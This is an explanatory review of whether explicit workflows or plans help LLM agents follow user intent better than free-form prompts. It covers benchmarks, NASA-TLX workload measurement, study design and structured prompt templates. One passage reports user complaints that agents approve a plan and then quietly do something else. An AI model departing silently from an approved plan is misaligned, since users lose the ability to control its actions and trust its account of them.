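# Prompts versus explicit workflows for LLM agents: effects on user intent, cognitive load and reuse on new tasks

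## What prompts leave out and what a workflow adds

An LLM agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software, for example to search the web, fill in forms, edit files or send messages. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks an action. A tool performs the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

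People usually direct an agent with a prompt, a free-form request in ordinary language with no separate record of the steps to take. They can also use a workflow, an explicit list or graph of steps that a person can read and an agent can execute. A user can write a workflow by hand, or an agent can draft one for a particular task, which is called a plan. A user can also demonstrate the task once while the system records it and infers the steps. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that works this way. People who build such tools hope that a workflow will keep the agent closer to what the user wants, reduce the user's mental effort, and be reusable on similar tasks.

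Here, a workflow means a series of steps that the user can read and an agent executes, so the alternative to a workflow is a prompt rather than an agent. Developers often use the word differently. In Anthropic's guide, a workflow is a system in which a programmer's code fixes the order of the model's operations, while in an agent the model directs its own process. A customer-service program that always classifies a query and then routes it to a specialised prompt is a workflow in Anthropic's sense, even though the customer cannot see or change the steps.

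### Why users leave things out

Suppose a user in Boston types this:

> Plan a weekend in Chicago for me, leaving Friday after work and back Sunday night. Book the flights and a hotel, and keep it under $700.

The prompt doesn't mention that this user always flies direct and never books a hotel before reading its reviews. An agent could follow the prompt exactly and still book a connecting flight and a hotel with bad recent reviews.

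Habit is one reason people leave things out of prompts. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. Psychologists call the practical part of this tacit procedural knowledge, meaning know-how that people use but can't fully put into words. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three expert surgeons teaching a colonoscopy and told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the same surgeons in detail and built a checklist of 26 essential steps. While teaching, the most thorough surgeon had explained how to do 50% of those steps, and the other two had explained 30% and 26%. The surgeons had explained 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points.

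Careful questioning recovers part of what is missing. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening the airway and omitted 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decisions on average. In follow-up interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unaided and 66% once the interviewer used structured prompts. Both studies are tiny, and surgery differs from booking a hotel. The preference for direct flights is hardly tacit, since the user could easily state it if asked. Judging hotels by their reviews is closer to the surgeons' case, because the user may recognize a bad hotel at a glance but struggle to write down which details in the reviews show that it is bad.

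Users also omit what they have not yet decided. The traveller may want a checked bag only after seeing a fare that includes one. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, calls this a triggered preference and separates it from preferences that the user already holds but has not mentioned. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025 with users simulated by another LLM. On the shopping tasks, the agents scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that the user had not mentioned, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered ones. The gap is partly due to the benchmark's design, because the simulated user reveals a triggered preference only when the agent happens to mention the relevant feature. *AcCoRD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind for every model in both domains, but the strongest model on the travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored higher on them (0.65)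 than on preferences that no available option could meet (0.61).

The remaining reason is that users cannot foresee what the agent needs to be told. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, built a theory around this difficulty. Older software offers buttons and menus, so a user who wants bold text can find the button for it. An LLM accepts any request at all, which removes the hunt for the right button and leaves the user to work out the request. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates how the model can produce a good result. They divide it into three gaps, and the Chicago trip has room for all of them:

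- The capability gap concerns how to frame a goal so that the model can accomplish it. The traveller may not know whether the agent can open review sites, or how it would weigh one review against another.
- The instruction gap concerns wording. "A good hotel" could mean a quiet one, a central one or one with four stars.
- The intentionality gap appears when the result arrives. Someone who has not compared any flights has little to judge the itinerary against, and may accept it because it looks complete.

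Chatting back and forth narrows these gaps, but Subramonyam and colleagues note that it takes time to read each output and rewrite the request, and that people have a well-documented tendency to fixate on the first solution they see. Their account is theoretical and dates from the early days of ChatGPT, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design challenge and recommends both better interfaces and models that understand users better.

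### How much a better model can fill in

Models can guess many of the requirements that users leave unstated, but not all of them, so a workflow is still useful for supplying the rest. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that left out some of 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, one of them travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The direct-flight rule is closer to these conditional requirements, and it is also personal, so a model could not infer it from general knowledge of what travellers like.

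Those models are old now, but newer ones show the same pattern. *EverydayBench*, published in November 2026, scored a group of frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 77 everyday digital tasks. These models lost points for poor recognition of intent 16.5 times per 100 graded components. Each time, the output met the explicit request but missed an implicit need. In over half of these cases, the model had failed to check what else must be true for the user's plan to work. A group of cheaper models lost points this way 22.3 times per 100. Across all kinds of error, most of the frontier group's deductions were of a single point, so these are usually flaws in a usable result.

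In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) report that the best of 16 models satisfied every hidden requirement in only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. However, they kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model failed it, so the figure reflects deliberately hard cases rather than ordinary requests.

An agent could also ask the user for what the prompt leaves out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for varied simulated users. Most omissions were in tasks that called for information, and on those tasks only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and more than half were about something the user had already said.

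An agent can sometimes infer what a prompt leaves out without asking the user. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined agent sessions in which the first instruction was incomplete. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52.49% of the useful later requirements from what had already happened, such as an error message. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, but even if it is accurate, the user would still have to supply nearly half of the requirements, and a workflow is one way to draw them out.

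### The same trip as a graph

Before booking anything, the agent could turn the Chicago prompt into a plan. The last column shows which steps must finish before another can start, and these dependencies determine the shape of the graph.

| Step | What the agent will do | Starts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search flights from Boston to Chicago, out Friday after 5 pm, back Sunday evening | – |
| 2 | Search central hotels for two nights | – |
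| 3 | Choose the cheapest flight | 1 |
| 4 | Choose the hotel with the most stars that fits the remaining budget | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Book the flight and the hotel | 3, 4 |
| 6 | List sights and restaurants near the hotel | 4 |

Step 3 shows the user a choice that the agent would otherwise have made without telling them. The user reads "cheapest", remembers the last missed connection, and changes the line to "cheapest direct flight". The missing review step is harder to notice because nothing in the table is wrong. A user who does notice can insert "read recent guest reviews of the five best candidates" between steps 2 and 4.

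The plan contained no information about this user that wasn't already in the prompt. The agent wrote down its own assumptions, and everything new came from the user's reaction to them. A demonstration, by contrast, can capture details the user doesn't think to mention. If the user had booked a trip while the system recorded it, the recording would have included the click on the "nonstop" filter and the ten minutes on a review site.

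Even the corrected graph is incomplete. It doesn't specify how much extra the user would pay to fly direct, or what the agent should do if no direct flight fits the budget. The step "Read recent guest reviews" doesn't specify which complaints rule a hotel out. The graph also omits the user's reason for flying direct. Someone who hates missed connections might accept a four-hour layover, while someone short of time would not. The checked bag is missing because the user hasn't thought of it yet.

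### Where intent can get lost

The user's wishes have to survive three passages, and a workflow can help with one and do nothing for another.

The user must first put their goals and preferences into a prompt or a workflow. The trip example has so far covered only this stage. Researchers call success at this stage intent capture, meaning how fully the system's version of the task matches what the user wants, including how they want the agent to do it.

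The agent must then act on the representation. Even if the corrected graph contains "cheapest direct flight", the agent may still book the connecting flight. Success at this stage is called execution faithfulness. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to sort 6,623 accounts of agent failure from eight Reddit communities. Of these, 11.5% were about departures from the expected course of execution, such as a plan the user had approved. One paraphrased complaint was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Only 1.8% were about the plan itself, for example that it was needlessly complicated.

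These figures are shares of what people chose to post, so they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often bore no relation to the ones most common on Reddit. The complaints do show that approving a plan does not guarantee the agent will follow it. Agents may be improving, since complaints of all kinds about not following instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026.

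Finally, a user's wishes must carry over to new tasks. Suppose the same user wants a weekend in a small coastal town next month, a task variant with the same procedure but different details. Changing the city in the saved graph is easy, but the town's airport may have no direct flights from Boston, in which case the direct-flight rule that worked for Chicago returns an empty list. The graph also doesn't mark which wishes applied only to one trip, such as the $700 limit, and which are the user's general habits, such as reading reviews. A saved prompt has the same problem, though it may transfer better because it commits the agent to less.

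### Four features that tend to arrive together

A study might give one group a chat box and another an editable graph built from a demonstration. These conditions differ in at least four respects, each of which can be present without the others, so a better result in the second group wouldn't show that the graph was the cause.

One difference is that the workflow contains more information than the prompt. The Chicago user could have fixed both omissions without a workflow by adding "direct flights only, and read the reviews before you book a hotel" to the prompt. A fair test of the graph would compare it with that longer prompt. But longer prompts are not always better. Yang and colleagues found that as they added requirements to a single prompt, up to 19, accuracy on those requirements fell by as much as 19%, and it fell more for the smaller of the two models. Current models may handle long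 lists better.

An agent can write itself an explicit plan and follow it without showing it to anyone. Anthropic's guide recommends a hidden version of this to developers, who can split a task into a chain of simpler model calls and check the results between calls, trading speed for accuracy. Any accuracy gained this way comes from splitting up the task, without the user's involvement.

Visibility means that the user can see the steps. Even a read-only list would have exposed "cheapest flight" in time to stop the booking, though the user would then have had to rewrite the prompt. Visibility helps only users who look at the steps, and it should help most where failures are hard to notice. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

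An editable workflow lets the user change step 3 and leave the other five alone. But the user also has to read the steps, judge them and decide what to change. This adds to cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, which studies often measure with a questionnaire called NASA-TLX. A drafted plan is also a first output, so the fixation that Subramonyam and colleagues describe could apply to it. For example, the user might adjust the hotel and flight steps without ever asking whether Chicago was worth a flight that weekend.

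## How studies measure intent, effort and transfer to new tasks

Reading and correcting an agent's plan is worth the effort only if the agent then does more of what the user wanted, or if the plan saves work on later tasks. To find out whether it is, researchers have to measure intent, effort and transfer. Intent is the hardest to measure, because only the user can know what they want, and users are sometimes unsure themselves.

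### Did the agent do what the user wanted?

The simplest way to measure whether an agent captured a user's intent is to ask the user. In their study of the ALLOY browser extension, Li and colleagues asked participants whether each outcome was satisfactory and let them keep trying until it was. First-attempt success is the share of tasks that satisfy the user on the first run. It makes sense to let users judge, because the preferences are theirs. But they can object only to what they notice, and someone who wanted a direct flight may miss a layover in an itinerary that looks complete. Some participants also have lower standards than others, or just want the session to end. And a satisfaction rating can't separate intent capture from execution faithfulness, because a good trip could come from a good plan or from an agent that ignored a bad one.

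These problems get worse when the researcher assigns the goal. Li and colleagues gave participants written scenarios, such as planning a weekend in Chicago or New York, and told them not to copy the wording into their prompts. The study therefore measures how well people convey the researcher's wishes to the agent. Participants may not have the unstated preferences that a workflow is supposed to draw out, which would hide a real benefit. Because they lose nothing if the plan is bad, they may instead approve of a tidy diagram without looking closely at the result, which would exaggerate the benefit.

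Studies can measure intent better if participants bring a task they actually need done and write down what they care about before they see any output. The researcher can then check the result against each item. The list will miss preferences that form later, so it also helps to ask again after participants have used the result. Someone booking a flight, for example, may not realize until later that they need a checked bag.

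A study can use an LLM judge to measure how well an output matches the user's intent, which costs less than using participants. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) compared short prompts with structured ones that describe a task under eight headings, such as purpose, audience and tone. A judge model scored each output from 1 to 5 for "goal alignment". A 5 means that the audience, purpose, depth and format all match and the user could use the output immediately. A 3 means that the output completes the task but takes the wrong direction, for example a literary essay for someone who needed a framework for a decision.

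That rubric covers the right thing, but Peng wrote the 60 tasks for the experiment, so there was no user whose intent the judge could check. For short prompts, the judge guessed the most likely intent. In a follow-up, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), the judge again guessed for short prompts but compared the other outputs with their written specifications. Peng acknowledges that this gives short prompts a "free pass". Scores for structured prompts have a different problem because, in one condition, an LLM expanded a single sentence into a specification of about 1,000 words that no user reviewed. An output that fully matched that specification could earn a 5 even if the LLM had made up the wrong audience.

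Other researchers write down a correct sequence of actions and count how many of them the agent performs. If the sequence is a plan that the user has approved, this is a good test of execution faithfulness. As a test of intent, it is too strict because an agent loses points for finding the right hotel on a map instead of in a list, though the traveller wouldn't care. It is also too lenient, since an agent can get full marks by performing every listed action and then pick a hotel with terrible recent reviews. If the researcher wrote the sequence, it reflects the researcher's preferences.

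Experts can also rate the results without knowing which tool produced them, so enthusiasm for a new interface doesn't affect the scores. They can catch mistakes that the user missed, such as a museum visit scheduled for a Monday, when the museum is closed. But unless they have the user's own list of preferences, they can rate only general quality and can't tell, for example, whether the user would accept a layover to save sixty dollars.

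Ratings of perceived control or trust don't measure whether an agent follows the user's intent. A user can feel in control of an agent that is ignoring the plan, and trust is useful only when it is calibrated, meaning higher when the agent is right.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Most researchers measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from aviation that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024.

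After a task, participants rate it on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number always means more workload. In the original version, participants also look at all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that matters more to workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. The raw version skips this step and averages the six ratings:

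$$\text{Raw} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{Weighted} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The table shows invented ratings for one person who planned one trip by editing a plan and another by writing a prompt.

| Scale | What it asks | Weight | Editing a plan | Writing a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much mental activity did the task require? | 5 | 70 | 40 |
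| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it require? | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good) | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed did you feel? | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| **Raw score** | | | **40** | **45** |
| **Weighted score** | | | **52** | **48** |

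Editing the plan was less work on the raw score but more on the weighted score, because this person thinks of workload mainly as mental demand and effort. A total can also fall for reasons that have little to do with mental effort. Here, editing the plan took more thought, but the person was happier with the result, which lowered the raw score.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) looked at 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores and found that the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive, "so it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) defends weighting because it shows which sources of workload matter to each person and is easy to include with current survey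 software.

### What its critics found

*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews a random sample of 75 CHI papers that measured workload. The papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measures, from mental workload to task difficulty. Fourteen had modified the scales, and only 16 reported whether the ratings were weighted. Twenty compared the individual scales instead of the overall score. Babaei and colleagues consider this a mistake because the overall score is the validated measure. Hart sees the separate scales as one of the questionnaire's strengths because they help designers find the source of a problem. For a workflow tool it makes sense to report both, since the total alone would not have shown the extra thinking in the example above.

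Babaei and colleagues also object to treating NASA-TLX as a measure of cognitive load. In educational psychology, where the term comes from, cognitive load means how much a lesson taxes a learner's working memory, and it has its own questionnaires. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in how the NASA-TLX scales are designed and how researchers round the ratings could bias results. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) calls for a systematic way to choose among the many available measures, and *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026) proposes a framework for making that choice.

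The most worrying result is that workload scores were no higher for a harder task than for an easier one in an experiment by Babaei and colleagues. They had 98 people type with a single key, selecting letters as the computer highlighted groups of them in turn. Some participants had a full second for each highlight and the others had half a second. The faster version was clearly harder, as people needed 11.8 scans per character instead of 5.6. But its average workload score was 48, against 52 for the slower version, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scores also correlated only weakly with typing performance (−0.23), so a lower workload score isn't evidence of better work.

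Each participant in that experiment saw only one speed, so they had nothing to compare it with. Kuo and colleagues had 162 people each complete an easy version and two harder versions of an email, shopping or chatbot task. In all three tasks, average ratings were higher for both harder versions than for the easy one. NASA-TLX therefore seems more useful when the same person rates both tools. Two tools may demand different amounts of work even if separate groups give them similar scores.

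Even then, workload ratings are relative. Hart warns that a demanding task can affect the rating of the next one, and that no score marks the point where workload becomes too high. Babaei and colleagues note that the scale isn't linear, so a rise from 20 to 40 may not represent the same extra work as a rise from 60 to 80. They recommend statistical tests that use only the order of the ratings.

### Can an agent forecast the effort?

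If an LLM could predict NASA-TLX ratings, designers could compare a prompt box with a plan editor before recruiting anyone. In September 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this. The agents took on the persona of either an AI or a human, and either read the task materials or carried out the task. Agents with a human persona that carried out the task did best. Their ratings had a correlation of up to 0.834 with the human averages, with the highest on the chatbot task. Some of that correlation is probably easy to achieve, because the comparison covers all six scales and it takes little insight to guess that a chat is more mentally than physically demanding.

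The agents were much worse at judging which of two designs was harder. One version of the shopping site had awkward rules about quantities and sign-up, and another hid product names and moved information to a separate guide. Converted to raw scores out of 100, people's ratings were 26 for the awkward rules and 33 for the bad layout, while the best agents' ratings were 31 for the rules and 25 for the layout. The agents also reversed the human order on the email task, though people's ratings differed little there. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same reversal. On the easy version of the email task, people reported a workload of 48, while the agents whose ratings correlated best with people's predicted about 10.

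Kuo and colleagues conclude that agents may be able to tell when a change makes a task harder, but may not reliably compare two different changes. Comparing a prompt box with a plan editor therefore still requires human participants, because the two demand different kinds of work.

### Time, turns and corrections

Logs avoid some of the problems with questionnaires. Time is the obvious measure, but studies should separate the minutes a user spends working from the minutes spent waiting for the agent. Even then, a short time can mean that the user approved the plan without reading it. Kuo and colleagues point out that good performance can hide high workload, because people may work much harder to keep their error rate low.

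Counting turns tends to favour workflows, because a user might make nine changes to a plan and press "run" once, which counts as one turn, while a chat user who sends nine short messages takes nine. Peng reports that structured prompts cut follow-up rounds from 3.33 to 1.13, but the figures come from a survey of 20 people recalling their own use. The length of corrections, in words or characters, is a fairer measure, though it misses reading and thinking, such as the time a user spends deciding whether to delete a step with one click. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which has users specify what an agent may change and what it must leave alone, acknowledges that deciding this adds to their workload.

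Workflows also move effort from later tasks to the first one. Suppose a workflow takes 12 minutes to build and run once and 2 minutes to adapt each time after that, while a prompt takes 5 minutes every time. The workflow takes 7 minutes longer on the first task, but its total time is lower by the third reuse. A study that covers only one task would miss the time saved later, and a study that covers only reuse would miss the time spent building the workflow.

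### Testing transfer fairly

To measure transfer, researchers can give participants a variant of the original task and record first-attempt success, the number of corrections, and whether earlier preferences survived. To compare workflows with prompts, they have to do this in every condition. Li and colleagues gave variants only to participants who were using the full ALLOY system. Their results can show that people are able to adapt a workflow, but people can reuse prompts too. For example, a user could paste in an old prompt, replace "Chicago" with "Portland", and perhaps do just as well. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much of the success came from the workflow and how much from the ease of the second task.

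Results also depend on which variants a study tests. A saved workflow might do well when only the city changes but badly when a step fails, for example because the new town has no direct flights, so a single average across variants could be misleading.

The prompt condition also needs the same model, settings, practice time and number of attempts as the workflow condition. Peng's follow-up study ran the short prompts at a temperature of 0.7, which makes outputs vary at random, and the structured prompts at 0. The structured prompts also contained far more information. Peng acknowledges both differences, but the study can't isolate the effect of structure because of them.

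The difference in information is harder to fix, because a workflow is partly meant to find out what the user wants. A good study would compare the workflow with two prompts. A long prompt with the same information isolates the effect of the list or graph, while the short prompt a person would normally type is needed to show whether the whole tool helps.

### Comparing the same people or different people

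In a within-subjects study, each person uses both tools, and the researcher analyses the difference between that person's two scores. This paired comparison removes much of the variation between people, since someone who rates everything as exhausting does so for both tools. An unpaired comparison uses two separate groups, so the differences between people stay in the data as noise.

When each participant tries every version, the order can affect the result because people improve with practice and get tired. Researchers usually counterbalance the order, which means having equal numbers of people follow each one. Kuo and colleagues used all six possible orders of their three versions and gave each version a different scenario, so that nobody repeated a task.

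Counterbalancing doesn't help when the tools affect each other unequally. Suppose the Chicago user edits a plan first and sees the line "choose the cheapest flight". When they write a prompt an hour later, they will probably remember to ask for direct flights. Writing a prompt first doesn't teach them as much about editing plans. Averaging the two orders then makes the prompt look better than it would for someone who had never seen a plan. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the results from the tool each person used first, although that makes the comparison unpaired and leaves half as many people in each condition.

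### How many participants a study needs

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% threshold for significance. They express the size of the difference as a standardised effect, $d$. In a paired study, $d$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The number of people needed is then approximately:

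$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} + 2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The added 2 corrects for small samples. For an effect of 0.5, usually called medium, this gives 33.4, so the study needs 34 people. UCLA's *Power analysis for paired sample t test* similarly finds that a study with 35 people has 82% power to detect an effect of that size.

With only 12 people, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between people's two scores. If that standard deviation were 15 points on the NASA-TLX, a study of 34 people could reliably detect a difference of 7 or 8 points, but a study of 12 could detect only a difference of 13 or more.

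Unpaired studies need many more participants than paired ones. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared two groups of 10 and found an effect of 0.89 on completion time. With groups that small, it had only 47% power to detect an effect of that size, and reaching 80% would have taken 21 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.5 would have taken 64 per group, or 128 people in total, compared with 34 in a paired study. This comparison holds if each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, and a higher correlation would make the saving from pairing larger.

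Most studies of interfaces are small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 review that found a median sample of 20 people in CHI user studies. A paired design with 20 people can reliably detect only standardized effects of about 0.66 or larger.

A small study that finds a significant difference is likely to exaggerate it. In a paired test with 12 people, only an observed standardised effect of at least 0.64 can reach significance. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in favour of the better tool will be more than twice the true size. *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter, recommends working out in advance which effects could be significant with a given sample, and deciding on the smallest effect that would matter.

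Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If two tools are the same and a researcher compares them on eight independent ratings, the chance of at least one significant difference is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. Ratings of the same experience usually correlate, so the real chance is somewhat lower. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.006. This also makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to choose one main outcome before collecting data. Peng applied no correction in the first study and describes the results that involve multiple comparisons as exploratory.

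Small studies can still be useful if they state their limits. *Bloom* (2025) tested an LLM-based tool for behaviour change on 54 people. The paper reports that this was enough to detect moderate or large changes within each person, but too few to detect small or moderate differences between its two groups.

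## Structured prompts and guided questions

Users can tell an agent more about what they want without writing out steps, either by filling in a template with headings such as purpose, budget and tone, or by answering questions before the agent starts work. Either method might have revealed the Chicago user's preference for direct flights. If these methods work as well as a workflow, the explicit steps add less than they seem to.

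### The eight fields of 5W3H

5W3H takes the journalist's five questions (what, why, who, when and where) and adds three that begin with "how". Peng built a format called PPS (Prompt Protocol Specification) on these eight fields, and tested it in the two studies of structured prompts mentioned earlier. This is the Chicago prompt in 5W3H:

| Field | What goes in it | Chicago trip | Where the entry comes from |
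|---|---|---|---|
| What | The task and what counts as success | Plan a weekend trip, book flights and a hotel | Prompt |
| Why | Purpose | A short break | Guess |
| Who | Who the result is for | One adult | Prompt |
| When | Dates and deadlines | Leave Friday after work, return Sunday night | Prompt |
| Where | Place or setting | Chicago, from Boston | Prompt and the user's location |
| How-to-do | Method or steps | Direct flights only; read recent reviews before choosing a hotel | User adds it |
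| How-much | Quantities and limits | Under $700 | Prompt |
| How-feel | Tone and style | Relaxed | Guess |

Both preferences missing from the original prompt belong under "how-to-do". An empty box with that label may or may not remind the user of them. Peng's online platform can also use an LLM to fill in the fields from a single sentence. The LLM has no record that this user always flies direct, so it would probably produce something generic, such as "compare fares on several sites". The user would then have to notice what was missing, just as with a drafted plan.

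The "how-to-do" field can hold a list of steps, so a structured prompt can contain a workflow. In Peng's example, a guide to Tokyo, the steps only give the order of the guide's sections. All the tasks in these experiments ask for a piece of writing, such as a travel guide or a market analysis. No agent searched for flights or booked anything, so the results are evidence about intent capture, but they don't show whether an agent would follow the fields while using tools.

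PPS stores the fields as JSON, which software turns into prose before sending it to the model. A user can lock a field to mark it as non-negotiable, but Peng notes that current LLMs don't enforce the lock.

### Scores in three languages

In the first study, Peng had three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi) write texts in Chinese for 60 tasks. Each task had three prompts, for a total of 540 outputs: a single sentence, the 5W3H fields as raw JSON, and the fields in prose. The second study added English, Japanese and a fourth prompt, in which an LLM had expanded the single sentence into all eight fields. This brought the total to 2,160 outputs, including the 540 Chinese outputs from the first study, so the second study doesn't replicate the first result. The table shows the average scores for goal alignment, which the LLM judge rated from 1 to 5.

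| Language | Single sentence | Raw JSON | Fields written by hand | Fields written by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.34 | 4.09 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| English | 4.49 | 2.45 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Japanese | 4.64 | 3.39 | 4.44 | 4.39 |

Structured prose scored higher than the single sentence only in Chinese. It scored significantly lower in English and also lower in Japanese. Peng puts more weight on the last two columns, where the differences are small and not statistically significant, and concludes that users can let an LLM write the fields. That may be so, but leaving the fields out gave higher scores in English and Japanese.

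Even in Chinese, the benefit depended on the task. Hand-written fields raised goal alignment from 3.82 to 4.50 for business analyses but lowered it from 4.80 to 4.53 for travel guides. Peng explains that a request to analyse a market could mean many things, while most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want much the same one. But the judge guessed the intent behind short prompts, so it did not mark a model down for ignoring an unusual, unstated preference, such as never changing planes.

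The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the three models tested, and it gave its own outputs nearly perfect scores for every kind of prompt. When Peng excluded those outputs from the Chinese results, the advantage of structured prose over a single sentence grew from 0.26 to 0.36 points.

### Why short prompts get inflated scores

The judge also scored five general qualities, including whether the output kept to the user's constraints. All 180 outputs from single-sentence prompts got a perfect 5 on this, because those prompts set no constraints. Structured prompts set many, and their outputs averaged 4.47. Peng argues that these perfect scores inflate the average for single-sentence prompts and make structured prompts look worse than they are.

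The argument is right about the constraints score, but it explains little of the gap. Short prompts led by 0.31 points across all five qualities in the Chinese test, and still led by 0.26 without the constraints score. Some of the remaining lead may have a similar cause, since a long prompt also gives the judge more to find missing when it scores whether the task is complete. The published averages can't show how much.

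Peng describes a second kind of inflation. With short Chinese prompts, the three models' average scores across the five qualities were very close, which makes short prompts look reliable. Peng attributes this to all the models getting nearly full marks. But on goal alignment in Chinese, the models differed more with short prompts than with hand-written fields. In English they differed by almost the same amount with both, and in Japanese they differed more with the hand-written fields.

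Peng recommends judging every output against a statement of intent written before the prompts, but none of the three 5W3H studies did this.

### The headings or the content?

Peng (2026) fixed some of these problems in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*. The judge was not one of the tested models, and every prompt ran at the same temperature. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old, and produced 3,240 outputs. It also included two other popular templates. CO-STAR has fields for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format, and RISEN has fields for role, instructions, steps, end goal and limits.

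Single-sentence prompts averaged 4.46 for goal alignment, compared with 4.93 for LLM-written 5W3H fields and 4.98 for both CO-STAR and RISEN. Peng concludes that the benefit comes from breaking a request into parts, whichever parts they are, but acknowledges that scores this close to the maximum could hide real differences between the templates.

The hand-written 5W3H prompts are a problem for this conclusion. They had the same eight fields as the LLM-written ones, yet in English they averaged 4.25, compared with 4.97 for the LLM-written prompts and 4.50 for a single sentence. If dividing the request into parts were enough, both 5W3H versions should have beaten the single sentence. The content of the fields seems to have mattered more. No condition put the same information into an ordinary paragraph, a comparison that would settle the question.

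The benefit also varied by model. LLM-written fields raised the average by 1.01 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.18 for GPT-4o. Peng takes this as a sign that structure makes up for a weaker model's poorer guesses. But Claude started at 4.78 on a scale that ends at 5, so it couldn't have gained more than 0.22.

The same paper reports a study of 50 people, most of them in technical jobs. Each person chose a real task of their own and used their usual AI model, most often DeepSeek or Doubao. They first sent a single sentence, then a 5W3H prompt that Peng's platform wrote, and finally their edited version of that prompt. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 out of 5 to 3.66 and then to 4.04. Participants reported needing 1.62 rounds of interaction with 5W3H and 4.05 without it, and 82% said they had to adjust at most two of the eight fields.

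All participants went through the three versions in the same order, so practice could account for part of the rise. By the last version, they had seen two results for their task and knew what was wrong with them, so they might have improved an ordinary prompt just as much. Practice explains the first rise less well because participants didn't edit that 5W3H prompt, but they could probably guess which version was supposed to be better. Peng calls the fixed order a fundamental limitation. Peng also discloses having created PPS and the platform and having carried out every stage of the research alone.

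### A checklist that changed the task

In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) tested a shorter template with three parts: a role or rules for the model, the context, and the format of the answer. The experiment compared short prompts, checklist prompts, and prompts that told the model to ask clarifying questions first. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced 24 outputs for each kind of prompt, covering summaries, explanations, plans and code. The checklist prompts averaged 7.50 out of 8, the clarifying-question prompts 6.67 and the short prompts 5.67. Three team members ran one model each, no outside users took part, and the scoring wasn't blind.

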